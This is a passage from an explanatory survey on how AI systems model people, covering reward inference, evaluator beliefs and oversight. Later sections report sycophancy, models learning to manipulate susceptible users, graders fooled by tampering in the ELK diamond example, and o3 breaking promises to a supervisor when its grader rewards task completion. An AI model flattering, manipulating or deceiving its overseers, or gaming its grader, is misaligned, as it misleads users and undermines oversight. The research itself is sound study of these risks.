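These numbers are invented, and there is little direct evidence of how often such reversals happen. Most of the experiments above changed the user and kept the assistant the same, so they can't show whether simulators rank assistants correctly. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2025 study of 18 assistants for maths and writing, in which simulators with user profiles agreed better with people's evaluations. But in the *Overcooked* experiment above, an agent that did well with simulated partners came last with people. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare many assistants, then checking with people on a smaller set of tasks whether the ranking holds.

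The evidence against trusting absolute success rates is much stronger. Changing only the simulated user moved GPT-4o's success rate on the τ-bench shop tasks by 9 points in Seshadri and colleagues' experiments, and GPT-5.5's by 15 points in Jain and Sandhu's. The error varies with the task, so subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't correct it. With American participants, GPT-4o succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five runs with simulated customers, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had passed in three of the five. Chance probably explains part of the first gap, because an assistant with a true success rate of 20% would fail all five runs about a third of the time.

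A realistic simulated user wouldn't correct flaws in the scoring rule either. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people judged the task successful in 70.6% of the runs that τ-bench scored as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of the runs it scored as passes.

Training requires the most realistic simulated users, because the assistant can learn to exploit the simulator's errors. In Chen's data, 45% of real customers seemed to be considering a purchase after a sales pitch, compared with 75% of simulated ones. Suppose a gentler approach would leave 60% of either group considering a purchase. An assistant trained with simulated customers and rewarded when they consider a purchase would learn to use the pitch, although the gentler approach would work better with real customers. An assistant could also learn to ask too few questions if simulated users volunteer everything,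 or to keep a robotic manner if they rate it too generously.

None of these studies trained assistants against simulators of different fidelity and then tested them on people, so the size of the harm is unknown. It may sometimes be small, since Carroll and colleagues' cooking agent played well with people after practising with only a crude model of them. Jain and Sandhu propose training assistants against more and less faithful simulated users and comparing the results. The assistants would need to be tested on real users, because one that has learned to exploit a polite simulator will also do well when tested on another polite simulator.

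## How wrong a model of people can be before their wishes are misread

An assistant that serves people has to work out what they want, as well as predict what they will do next, so that it can help them get it in ways they haven't tried. The main formal version of this task is *inverse reinforcement learning*. A system observes a person's behaviour and infers a *reward function*, which scores each outcome by how much the person wants it. Like inverse planning, this requires a model of how wishes lead to behaviour.

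*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes two uses for an inferred reward function. A system that only has to imitate an expert can use any reward function that reproduces the expert's behaviour, even if it doesn't reflect the expert's aims, but a system meant to serve those aims needs the right one. This is harder to check, because we can compare a prediction with what a person does but can't observe their wishes directly.

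### A short-sighted student

Tom spends the evening watching television, which is worth 1 to him, instead of studying for an exam that would qualify him for a new job. His planning assistant assigns equal probability to him wanting the job, in which case passing is worth 4 to him, and not wanting it, in which case passing is worth −1. It assumes that he is noisily rational with $\beta = 1$ and that he gives the later benefit its full weight when he decides how to spend the evening.

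If Tom wants the job, this model gives television a probability of 1/(1 + e³), or 0.047. If he doesn't, the probability is 0.88. After one evening of television, the assistant concludes:

$$P(\text{wants the job} \mid \text{television}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.047}{0.5 \times 0.047 + 0.5 \times 0.88} \approx 0.05$$

After three such evenings it puts the odds at about 6,400 to 1 against, and cancels his exam booking.

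In fact Tom never looks further ahead than bedtime. He is equally likely to watch television whether or not he wants the job, so his evenings are no evidence either way, and the assistant's probability that he wants it should have stayed at 0.5. The assistant correctly predicts that he will watch television again tomorrow, and each correct prediction makes it more certain of its mistaken conclusion about the job.

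### Why behaviour can't separate wishes from mistakes

It might seem that the assistant would discover Tom's short-sightedness if it watched him for long enough. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it can't, unless it starts with some assumption about how he plans. They split a person into a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns wishes into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and errors. Together these produce the policy that an observer sees:

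$$\pi = p(R)$$

For any reward function, there is some planner that turns it into exactly the observed behaviour. All of these accounts fit everything Tom does:

- He wants the job but plans only as far as bedtime.
- He wants to do exactly what he does, and always chooses his best option.
- He wants nothing, and follows a fixed rule.
- He wants the opposite of what he does, and always chooses his worst option.

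More observation wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows what Tom would do in every possible situation. That knowledge lets the observer predict Tom perfectly but doesn't narrow down what he wants at all. Whatever the assistant does on Tom's behalf, some reward function consistent with his behaviour would give it a loss of at least half the largest possible.

When explanations fit equally well, people usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. The last three accounts of Tom are very simple by this measure, since each needs only a program for his behaviour and a line or two more. The realistic account needs a longer program because it also has to specify which of his tendencies are mistakes and how large each one is. His behaviour doesn't settle this, and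 people disagree about it between cultures and even with their own earlier judgements. Preferring the simplest explanation therefore favours the wrong accounts.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the realistic account is longer, and they give informal reasons for this. Their argument for a second problem is firmer. Suppose we reverse the sign of every wish in the realistic account and give Tom a planner that reverses the signs back. His behaviour is the same and the program is hardly any longer, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what Tom wants from its exact opposite.

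The solution is to add *normative assumptions* about which wishes are likely or what counts as a mistake. People evidently share many of these, because they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being foolish. One option is to learn the planner from tasks with a known goal. If Tom plays a puzzle for points and never looks more than two moves ahead, the assistant could assume that he plans his evenings in a similar way. Another option is to start with a noisily rational planner and adjust it until it fits the data.

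A third option is to look at how the person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think her cards are better. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think from his confident play that his cards are better. These opposite wishes lead to the same call. An observer who could read Alice's reasoning as a program, and knew what each variable stood for, could see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but nobody has such labels for the variables in a brain.

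### A tiny error with a large effect

Any of these assumptions will be somewhat wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how much that matters for a system that chooses the reward parameters $\theta$ under which its model gives the observed actions the highest probability. They write $\pi^*$ for how the person really chooses and $\tilde\pi$ for the system's model, with $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$ for the true and inferred parameters. They measure the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

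$$D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi) = \sum_a \pi^*(a) \log \frac{\pi^*(a)}{\tilde\pi(a)}$$

This is the average log-probability that a predictor loses by using $\tilde\pi$ when the actions really come from $\pi^*$.

Their first theorem applies to any setting with continuous actions, such as steering angles, and to any model, any data set and any $\epsilon$ above zero. It proves that there is a possible person who differs from the model by less than $\epsilon$ in every situation and for every reward, and for whom each observed action was the most likely one, but whose wishes the system gets badly wrong:

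$$\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 > \tfrac{1}{2} \sup_{\theta, \theta'} \lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert^2$$

In words, the squared error is more than half of the largest squared error possible.

A heating dial that turns from 0 to 1 shows how this can happen. Suppose someone likes a cool room but is oddly attracted to a band near the top of the dial that is only 0.0001 wide. A model that spreads his choices about evenly gives the band a probability of 1 in 10,000, but he actually chooses it once in 1,000. The divergence is only about 0.0014, and a narrower band would make it smaller. But each setting inside the band is about ten times as likely as any setting outside it, so a data set made up entirely of settings from the band is treated as his most likely behaviour. Every setting in that data set is near the top of the dial, so the system infers that he likes a hot room.

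This construction is adversarial. The quirk has to affect exactly the actions in the data, and those have to be actions the person rarely takes. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice.

### When small errors stay small

The second theorem assumes that the person's policy and the model are both *strongly log-concave* in the reward parameters. If $\theta$ is a single number, this means that a graph of an action's log-probability against $\theta$ bends downwards everywhere, with a second derivative of at most $-c$ for some positive $c$. An action then can't support two separate ranges of $\theta$ while counting against the values between them. Under this assumption,

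$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\, \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[ D_{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s; \theta^*) \,\|\, \tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s; \theta^*)\big)\right]$$

The left side averages over the data sets $D$ the person would produce, and the right side averages over the situations $s$ the person meets. The expected squared error in the reward is therefore at most $2/c$ times the average divergence.

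When data are plentiful, the model's average log-probability at the true parameters is lower than a perfect predictor's by exactly the KL divergence. No model can beat a perfect predictor, so the best-fitting parameters can improve on the true ones by at most that divergence. Strong log-concavity means that parameters at distance $d$ from the best-fitting ones have an average log-probability at least $\frac{c}{2}d^2$ lower. For the true parameters, therefore, $\frac{c}{2}d^2$ can't exceed the divergence.

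Suppose a woman repeatedly chooses between tea and coffee. Tea is worth $\theta$ more to her than coffee, where $\theta$ is between −2 and 2 and its true value is 1. A model with $\beta = 1$ predicts that she will choose tea 73% of the time, but she is more consistent and chooses it 80% of the time. The divergence is 0.0129. Over this range $c$ is 0.105, so the expected squared error is at most (2/0.105) × 0.0129 = 0.245, which corresponds to an error of 0.49. The system actually infers that $\theta$ is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, an error of 0.39.

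The two theorems are compatible because the second excludes the conditions that the first needs. The quirk with the dial appears suddenly at one value of $\theta$, which breaks the log-concavity that the second theorem requires. The second theorem also averages over the data the person would actually produce, and 999 out of 1,000 of his settings lie outside the band.

Log-concavity can also fail in less contrived cases. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which moving up is the best choice when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Seeing someone move up is therefore evidence for two separate ranges of the parameter.

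Skalse and Abate object that the distance between two sets of reward numbers poorly measures how much harm a mistake does. A reward function that gives tea 0.01 and coffee 0 is numerically very close to one that gives tea 0 and coffee 0.01, but the better drink is tea under the first and coffee under the second. If coffee stays at 0, raising tea from 1 to 100 changes the numbers a lot, but tea is still the better drink. They use a distance that is zero only when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and they conclude that very mild errors in the human model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Their standard is strict because it requires a guarantee for every reward function the person might have. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which Skalse and Abate say is false in most real cases.

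### Grids, a lunar lander and ten people

The guarantee can be too weak to be useful even where its assumptions hold. Hong and colleagues derive a version for short-sightedness, in which a reward one step later counts for $\gamma$ times as much. If the system assumes $\tilde\gamma$ and the person really uses $\gamma^*$, the average divergence is at most

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\, |\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|$$

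where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. With five actions, rewards up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the limit is 500. That guarantees nothing useful about a reward that can only lie between 1 and 4, as it did in their first experiment. The case for optimism therefore depends mainly on their experiments.

The first used three small grids in which a simulated person could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or take a longer route past lava to a goal worth 3. Moves went in the wrong direction 30% of the time. Some simulated people underestimated this risk and others were short-sighted, but the system assumed they were all noisily rational. Errors in its estimate of the goal's value grew at most in proportion to the divergence, and small divergences led to small errors.

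The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The system had to infer the pad's position from the flight. Some simulated players misjudged the engine's power and others were still learning the game. (Most methods assume that a person's policy doesn't change, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out.)

For the last test, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing and trained a network to copy them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A system that assumed near-perfect play was therefore wrong about where they were trying to land. When the researchers blended the copied human policy into the system's model, the error shrank steadily as the human share rose.

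These results are encouraging but narrow. Each unknown wish was a single number, and the ten players were represented by one average policy. The blend also moved the model directly towards the truth, whereas a real improvement might correct one bias and leave another.

### Assuming the wrong kind of mistake

Mistaking a short-sighted person for a noisily rational one can be a large modelling error. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases, including short-sightedness, optimism, loss aversion and an exaggerated sense of control over chance, and compared a system that knew the person's bias with one that assumed noisy rationality. The system with the wrong assumption would often have done better to ignore the person's behaviour and keep its initial guess, as Tom's assistant would have. In one of their grids, a short-sighted person walks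 to a nearby reward because the other is too far away for them to consider, and the system that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the distant reward can't be worth much more.

Often, an approximate correction was enough. A system given the kind of bias but not its strength usually did much better than one that modelled the person as noisily rational. So did a system that modelled short-sightedness as a fixed planning horizon when the person was discounting later rewards, or the reverse. For Tom's assistant, allowing for some short-sightedness matters more than knowing exactly when he goes to bed.

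A biased person can reveal more about their wishes than a perfectly rational one. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging between two cars, with four possible sets of wishes. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever he wanted, so the system typically gave his true wishes a probability of 0.25, no better than chance. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would go off the road to overtake if he cared enough about speed, and the probability rose to 0.50. Random mistakes can help for a similar reason. Someone who always picks the better of two options reveals only which one they prefer, but if they sometimes pick the worse one, how often they do so also shows how strong the preference is.

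This benefit requires an accurate model of the bias, which these systems had because the researchers had programmed the simulated people. Real people have several biases at once. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists two ways to improve the model: adding known biases by hand and learning the link between wishes and behaviour from data. For human feedback on AI systems, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* lets $\beta$ depend on the particular response being judged. Earlier methods lowered $\beta$ for a whole scenario likely to cause bias, so they also gave less weight to the answers of people who had avoided the bias.

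### Options the person never considered

A system can understand how someone chooses and still be wrong about which options they considered. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright wrapping makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet infers that she likes bright wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

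Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in small grids where a simulated person demonstrated a route and a robot inferred how much the person minded lava and long journeys. The table shows how much reward the robot lost on average by using the wrong list of options instead of the right one. A negative figure means the error happened to help.

| Could the person have chosen the best route? | Error in the robot's list | Average loss |
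|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options the person didn't have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options the person didn't have | 0.23 |
| No | Both | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most errors didn't change what the robot did. The large average in the last row comes from a few severe losses, the worst of which was 24.7. That average is very imprecise because each row has only 24 cases.

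The disasters happen because the robot is wrong about which options the person had. Suppose a person can take only two routes, both long and full of lava, and chooses the slightly less bad one. The robot's list leaves out the worse route and includes several short, safe ones that the person couldn't take. The chosen route is now the worst on the list, so the robot infers that the person likes lava and long routes. Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a generous list, since it is less likely to leave out the options that would make the person's choice look sensible, but the peanut example shows that such a list can still mislead the robot.

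### What the evaluator thinks the AI did

When a person rates an AI system's behaviour, the rating depends on what she believes the system did. In 2017, evaluators watched video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating such approval as approval of the behaviour the evaluator believes she saw. The system then learns that people want a grasp, even from feedback on a hand that missed.

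In their theory, an evaluator cares about certain *features* of behaviour, and each feature $\omega$ has a reward $R_\omega$. The AI does $\xi$ and the evaluator observes $o$. Her feedback depends on how strongly she believes each feature is present, $\epsilon_\omega(o)$, while the real value depends on how strongly it is present, $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$:

$$\text{feedback} = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\, R_\omega, \qquad \text{real value} = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\, R_\omega$$

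A system that knows $\epsilon$ can use the feedback to solve for the rewards, and then use $\lambda$ to value what really happened.

A simplified version of one of their examples has a hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. The evaluator wants the hand to press the button. She looks from below, so she sees which column each is in but not which row. She knows that the hand starts diagonally opposite the button. She watches three runs, each with one press:

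| What she sees | Where she thinks the hand was | Her score |
|---|---|---|
| The hand presses at once | Diagonally opposite | 0 |
| The hand moves into the button's column and presses | Beside the button | 0 |
| The hand moves into the column, takes a step she can't see, and presses | On the button with probability 1/3, beside it with probability 2/3 | 1/3 |

In the third run, three actions would leave her view unchanged. One moves the hand onto the button and two push it against a wall, and she considers all three equally likely. A system that ignores her beliefs values a press after the unseen step at 1/3, whether it hit the button or missed. A system that models her beliefs learns from the first two runs that a press in the wrong place is worth 0. Her third score of 1/3 must then be a third of the value of a correct press, so a correct press is worth 1.

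Nobody knows an evaluator's beliefs this precisely, so Lang and Forré ask when another model can replace the exact one. A model *covers* the true one if it can reproduce both the evaluator's feedback and the real values of all behaviour, whatever wishes she might have. It is *complete* if the feedback leaves only one possible set of real values. They prove that a model with both properties leads to the right values. Because it covers the true model, at least one of its reward settings matches both her feedback and the real values. Every other setting that matches her feedback gives those same values because the model is complete, so the system can use any of them.

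In the grid, the evaluator distinguishes only three positions for the hand: on the button, beside it and diagonally opposite. A system could instead distinguish all 16 combinations of hand and button positions. This model covers hers, and it is also complete if the system assumes that rotating or reflecting the grid doesn't change the reward. Without that assumption, an extra reward for pressing just above the button and an equal penalty for pressing just below it would cancel out in every score, because she can't tell those positions apart, so the model would not be complete. A more flexible model is therefore more likely to include the evaluator's real beliefs, but her feedback is less likely to determine the reward.

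Feedback also has to cover every kind of flaw that matters, though not every instance of it. Suppose valid code is worth 2 to an evaluator and a security hole is worth −5. She gives a score of 2 to a valid program because she doesn't notice its security hole. A system that knows she missed the hole learns only that valid code is worth 2, and can't tell whether she would mind a security hole at all. If she then gives −3 to another valid program whose hole she does notice, the system can infer that a hole is worth −5 and lower its estimate of the first program's value to −3.

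Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model from a large AI model, using its internal representations as the features. To imitate the evaluator's beliefs, developers could show the AI model only what she saw, prompt or train it to think like her, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this part speculative and report no experiments. A model prompted to answer like the evaluator may still represent the truth internally, in which case it would not share her blind spots.

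When a system is wrong about what a person believes, the error carries over into the wishes it infers. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses a related case, in which the learning system's own estimate of a partly hidden situation is wrong. It derives a term for the resulting error in the reward, separate from the usual error from limited data. Collecting more ratings does not by itself remove that term.

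An AI system with a good model of an evaluator's beliefs can also predict which failures she would mistake for successes. If the system is rewarded for her approval, it could use that model to tell her what she wants to hear.

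## What happens when an AI system models its overseer accurately

Priya asks an AI assistant to review her business plan, whose sales forecast is far too high. The assistant has learned from working with her before that she is proud of her forecasts and knows little accounting, so it can explain the mistake kindly and without jargon. It can also predict that she will rate its answer higher if it doesn't mention the mistake.

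The assistant can use the same agent model to give either answer, and a more accurate model would make both answers more effective. Which one it gives depends on whether its training rewarded it for improving people's plans or for pleasing people. Priya is its *overseer*, a person or automated grader who judges an AI system's behaviour and can correct or reward it. Developers often can't reward a system directly for what is true or wanted, so they reward it for what an overseer approves of. A system that predicts the overseer well can find cases where the overseer's approval differs from what is true or wanted.

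### Flattery takes hardly any detail

*Sycophancy* is telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Suppose an assistant's users often state a mistaken view, and 60% of them give a good rating only if the assistant agrees, while the other 40% do so only if it corrects them. An assistant trained on these ratings will learn to agree, because always agreeing earns more good ratings than always correcting. To do this, it only needs to know the view the user has just stated.

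With a more detailed model, the AI system could tell the people who prefer flattery from the 40% who prefer correction, and earn a good rating every time. It would then flatter fewer people, but the flattery would be harder to find, because a tester who prefers correction would never see it.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in five leading assistants and found that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched their views. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, and concluded that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Later that year, Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and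 Promotes Dependence* that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants rated the sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use the assistant again, so ratings alone would not have corrected the problem.

An AI system needs a more detailed model of its users to treat some of them differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the language models learned to recognise and manipulate them, while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

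If 2% of users are susceptible to a manipulative answer, and it gains one rating point with them but loses one with anyone else, giving it to everyone lowers the average rating by 0.96 points. A system that recognises 90% of the susceptible users and gives them the answer gains 0.018 points, averaged over all users. Its overall rating improves only if it mistakes fewer than about 1.8% of the other users for susceptible ones. If the answer loses only a tenth of a point with other users, the limit rises to about 18%, and a much cruder model of the user is enough.

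### What language models represent about users and graders

Language models form internal representations of the person they are talking to. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a property from a network's internal activity. The probes could estimate a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from an open model's activity during a conversation. Altering the model's representations of these traits also changed its answers.

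More recently, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reviews Anthropic's reports of grader representations in two of its models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was taking a grader into account, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, probes could distinguish training tasks with easily exploited scoring from those without, and this distinction grew during training. Suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and reduced the reward it earned.

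The last result is the most informative because it shows that the representation affected behaviour, whereas a probe can find information that a model never uses. The result does not show how detailed the representation was. A network that represented only "something is scoring this" could pass the same test as one that represented the grader's rules in full.

### The guarded diamond

An overseer who asks only for facts can have the same problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its *predictor* works out what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose predicted video people would rate highest. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might end with the diamond gone and the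 camera still showing it in place, and people would rate that video as highly as a real success.

The predictor must represent the tampering in some way, or it could not have predicted the video. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a *reporter*, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" using the predictor's internal calculations. They would train it on cases that are simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters could get all of these right:

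- The *direct translator* finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator checks those points for the diamond.
- The *human simulator* looks only at the actions and the predicted video. It works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

If the diamond is gone but still appears in the video, the translator answers that it is gone, while the simulator answers that it is still there. Asking the simulator therefore wouldn't protect people from a misleading video.

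Both reporters model people, but they need to represent different things about them. The translator has to represent what people mean by "diamond" and "in the room". It can leave out how people reach their conclusions and what they tend to overlook, which the simulator has to represent.

### Which reporter is easier to learn?

The simulator can fit the training data better than the translator if the people who label the videos make mistakes, because it reproduces those mistakes. But if people mislabel 1% of the videos, a perfect translator still matches 99% of the labels, so the simulator fits better only if it gets fewer than 1% of them wrong. A crude model of people is unlikely to be that accurate.

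A reporter can be partly dishonest with a much less detailed model of people than it would need to imitate all their labels. Suppose a few of the videos are dim, and when the diamond is missing from a dim video, people still label it safe 60% of the time. A reporter that learns to answer "safe" for every dim video will match more labels than one that always tells the truth. It has to learn only that one fact about people, and it can be honest about all the other videos.

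Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling mistakes aside. If every label is right, both reporters, the simulator and the translator, fit the labels perfectly, and other properties, such as simplicity, may decide which one training finds. They picture the predictor's knowledge and the person's as two networks of linked variables. The simulator has to contain the person's whole network and a way of reasoning with it. The translator only needs a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor's network, so the translator should be simpler than the simulator if the predictor is small or organised in a human way.

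The translator's rules get longer as the predictor's concepts move further from human ones, while the simulator stays the same size. In an invented example, the simulator might take 1,000 lines of code. The translator would take 200 lines if the predictor represents the world as solid objects, 600 if it uses molecules, 1,800 if it uses atoms and 5,400 if it uses fields.

| The predictor represents the world as | Direct translator | Human simulator |
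|---|---|---|
| Solid objects | 200 | 1,000 |
| Molecules | 600 | 1,000 |
| Atoms | 1,800 | 1,000 |
| Fields | 5,400 | 1,000 |

The reporter that simulates the overseer becomes the simpler one once the predictor models the world at the level of atoms. It would be simpler even with a less detailed predictor if the training questions were so easy that a 500-line model of people could answer them. Which reporter is simpler therefore depends on how much detail both the predictor and the model of people need.

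Limiting the reporter's computing time might favour the translator, which can reuse the predictor's work, while the simulator has to go through a person's reasoning again for each question. The translator has this advantage only if the training includes hard questions, because a simulator can answer easy ones quickly. Training could also reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, since the simulator ignores most of that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* objects that a simulator could use the state as a source of random numbers, which would make its answers vary without making them any truer.

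Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can think of one plausible situation in which it would fail. Their argument therefore shows that a system could learn the human simulator, not that real systems do. They also think training on easy questions might produce honest answers to hard ones. Christiano put the chance that some method works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

### Teaching a model what its grader wants

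Experiments on real language models have a similar difficulty. A model that aims to please its grader behaves identically to one that aims to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The bully's forgiving and strict teachers likewise behaved identically before he learned to apologise.

Højmark and colleagues separated them by changing what a model believed. They generated thousands of documents, such as articles and company memos, about a fictional world in which OpenAI's automated grader prefers one style of code and another authority prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described only what each party preferred, not how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

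Reversing both preferences was necessary because a model may treat one party's wishes as evidence of another's. In an early test, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law favoured a certain style, and inferred that the leadership favoured it too.

The researchers then compared how often the two copies used a given style:

$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

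Here $p$ is the rate at which the style appears in the work of the copy that learned the grader prefers it, and $q$ is the same rate for the copy that learned the other authority prefers it. If the two rates are 80% and 30%, the gap is 1.39 + 0.85, or about 2.23. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference more than the other authority's.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each version had been trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The original model had already favoured the grader, and the training may not have fully overcome this.

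They then tested four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. The results changed comparatively little when two of those other authorities conflicted with each other. This suggests the later versions had become more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to whatever they read in the documents.

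### Would it keep a promise?

A second experiment tested honesty instead of code style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it could finish its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty. The other set reversed this. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

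| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap by the same measure is about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. A test that involved falsifying records gave a similar pattern.

The late version broke its promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finishing the task, but it had done so about as often before reading any of the documents. Learning what this grader rewarded therefore did not make it less honest. After reading instead that the grader rewarded honesty, it nearly always kept its promise, even though the leadership supposedly wanted the task finished.

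The experiment shows that the later version's choices depended much more on what it believed about its grader. It doesn't show how detailed the model's own picture of a grader was, because the researchers supplied the crucial belief, which had only two possible values. That single belief was enough to change the model's behaviour. The method also doesn't measure whether the later version could have worked out a real grader's preferences more accurately than the earlier one. The later version may have understood graders better, or it may have made more use of an understanding that was no better.

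In a related test, training models to exploit flaws in their scoring also made them more responsive to the grader. The average difference in how often they used one coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, another open model.

The trend in o3 was also uneven. It was clear on short programming problems and the promise test, but mixed on two other main sets of tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on the open model Olmo 3, comparing versions from before and after its training on tasks with automatically checked answers, and did not find the effect. This kind of training therefore doesn't always make a model side with the grader, though the two models' training differed in many ways that could explain the different results.

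*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* also warns against concluding that reward was the final goal of the late version of o3. When questions involved reward, the model reasoned at great length about the purpose of the test, including what the testers might want it to believe they wanted. This is at least second-order theory of mind, but it could be consistent with almost any motive. A model might pursue a grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, and Højmark and colleagues' measure counts both cases.

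### Why training can favour a model of the grader

Nobody has to decide to teach a system to consider its grader. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains how traits spread during training with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes the average of a trait in a population. In its simplest form,

$$\Delta \bar{s} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r, s)}{\bar{r}}$$

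where $s$ is the trait, $r$ is the reward and a bar marks an average. Take an assistant that flatters the user in 10% of its answers. The flattering answers earn an average of 0.7 and the others 0.5, so the overall average is 0.52 and the covariance is 0.018. If training makes each answer more common in proportion to its reward, the share of flattering answers rises by 3.5 percentage points to 13.5%. After seven such rounds, it is above half. If the assistant never flatters at all, the covariance is zero and there is nothing for the reward to amplify.

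Real training methods adjust probabilities in more complicated ways, but a simple simulated learner behaved as the equation predicts. Its reward depended on the quality of its actions. The trait, which was merely correlated with that quality, became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a broader framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers verified it on several training setups. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

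Training on varied tasks can favor the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards over habits that each work in only one kind of task. Suppose each habit starts out 10,000 times as likely as the general strategy, and each round of training doubles the weight of any strategy that works in that round's task. After 20 rounds on one kind of task, that task's habit and the general strategy have both doubled 20 times, so the habit is still 10,000 times as likely. If the 20 rounds are split equally among four kinds of task, each habit doubles only five times, while the general strategy still doubles 20 times. The general strategy therefore gains on each habit by a factor of 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, and overtakes it.

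An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, gives a similar result. Enough variety in training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominate, however unlikely it is at the start. This favours a general model of graders over detailed knowledge of one grader's quirks, which is useful only with that grader.

### The case for modelling people as little as possible

One response is to keep models of people out of AI systems altogether. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) consider an advanced AI system that designs a transport network for a city. They would trust a design that looks good to us more if the system had no model of human judgement, because our inspection would then be an independent test. They compare this to an exam, where a student who studied past papers instead of the subject may score well only because she is good at exams.

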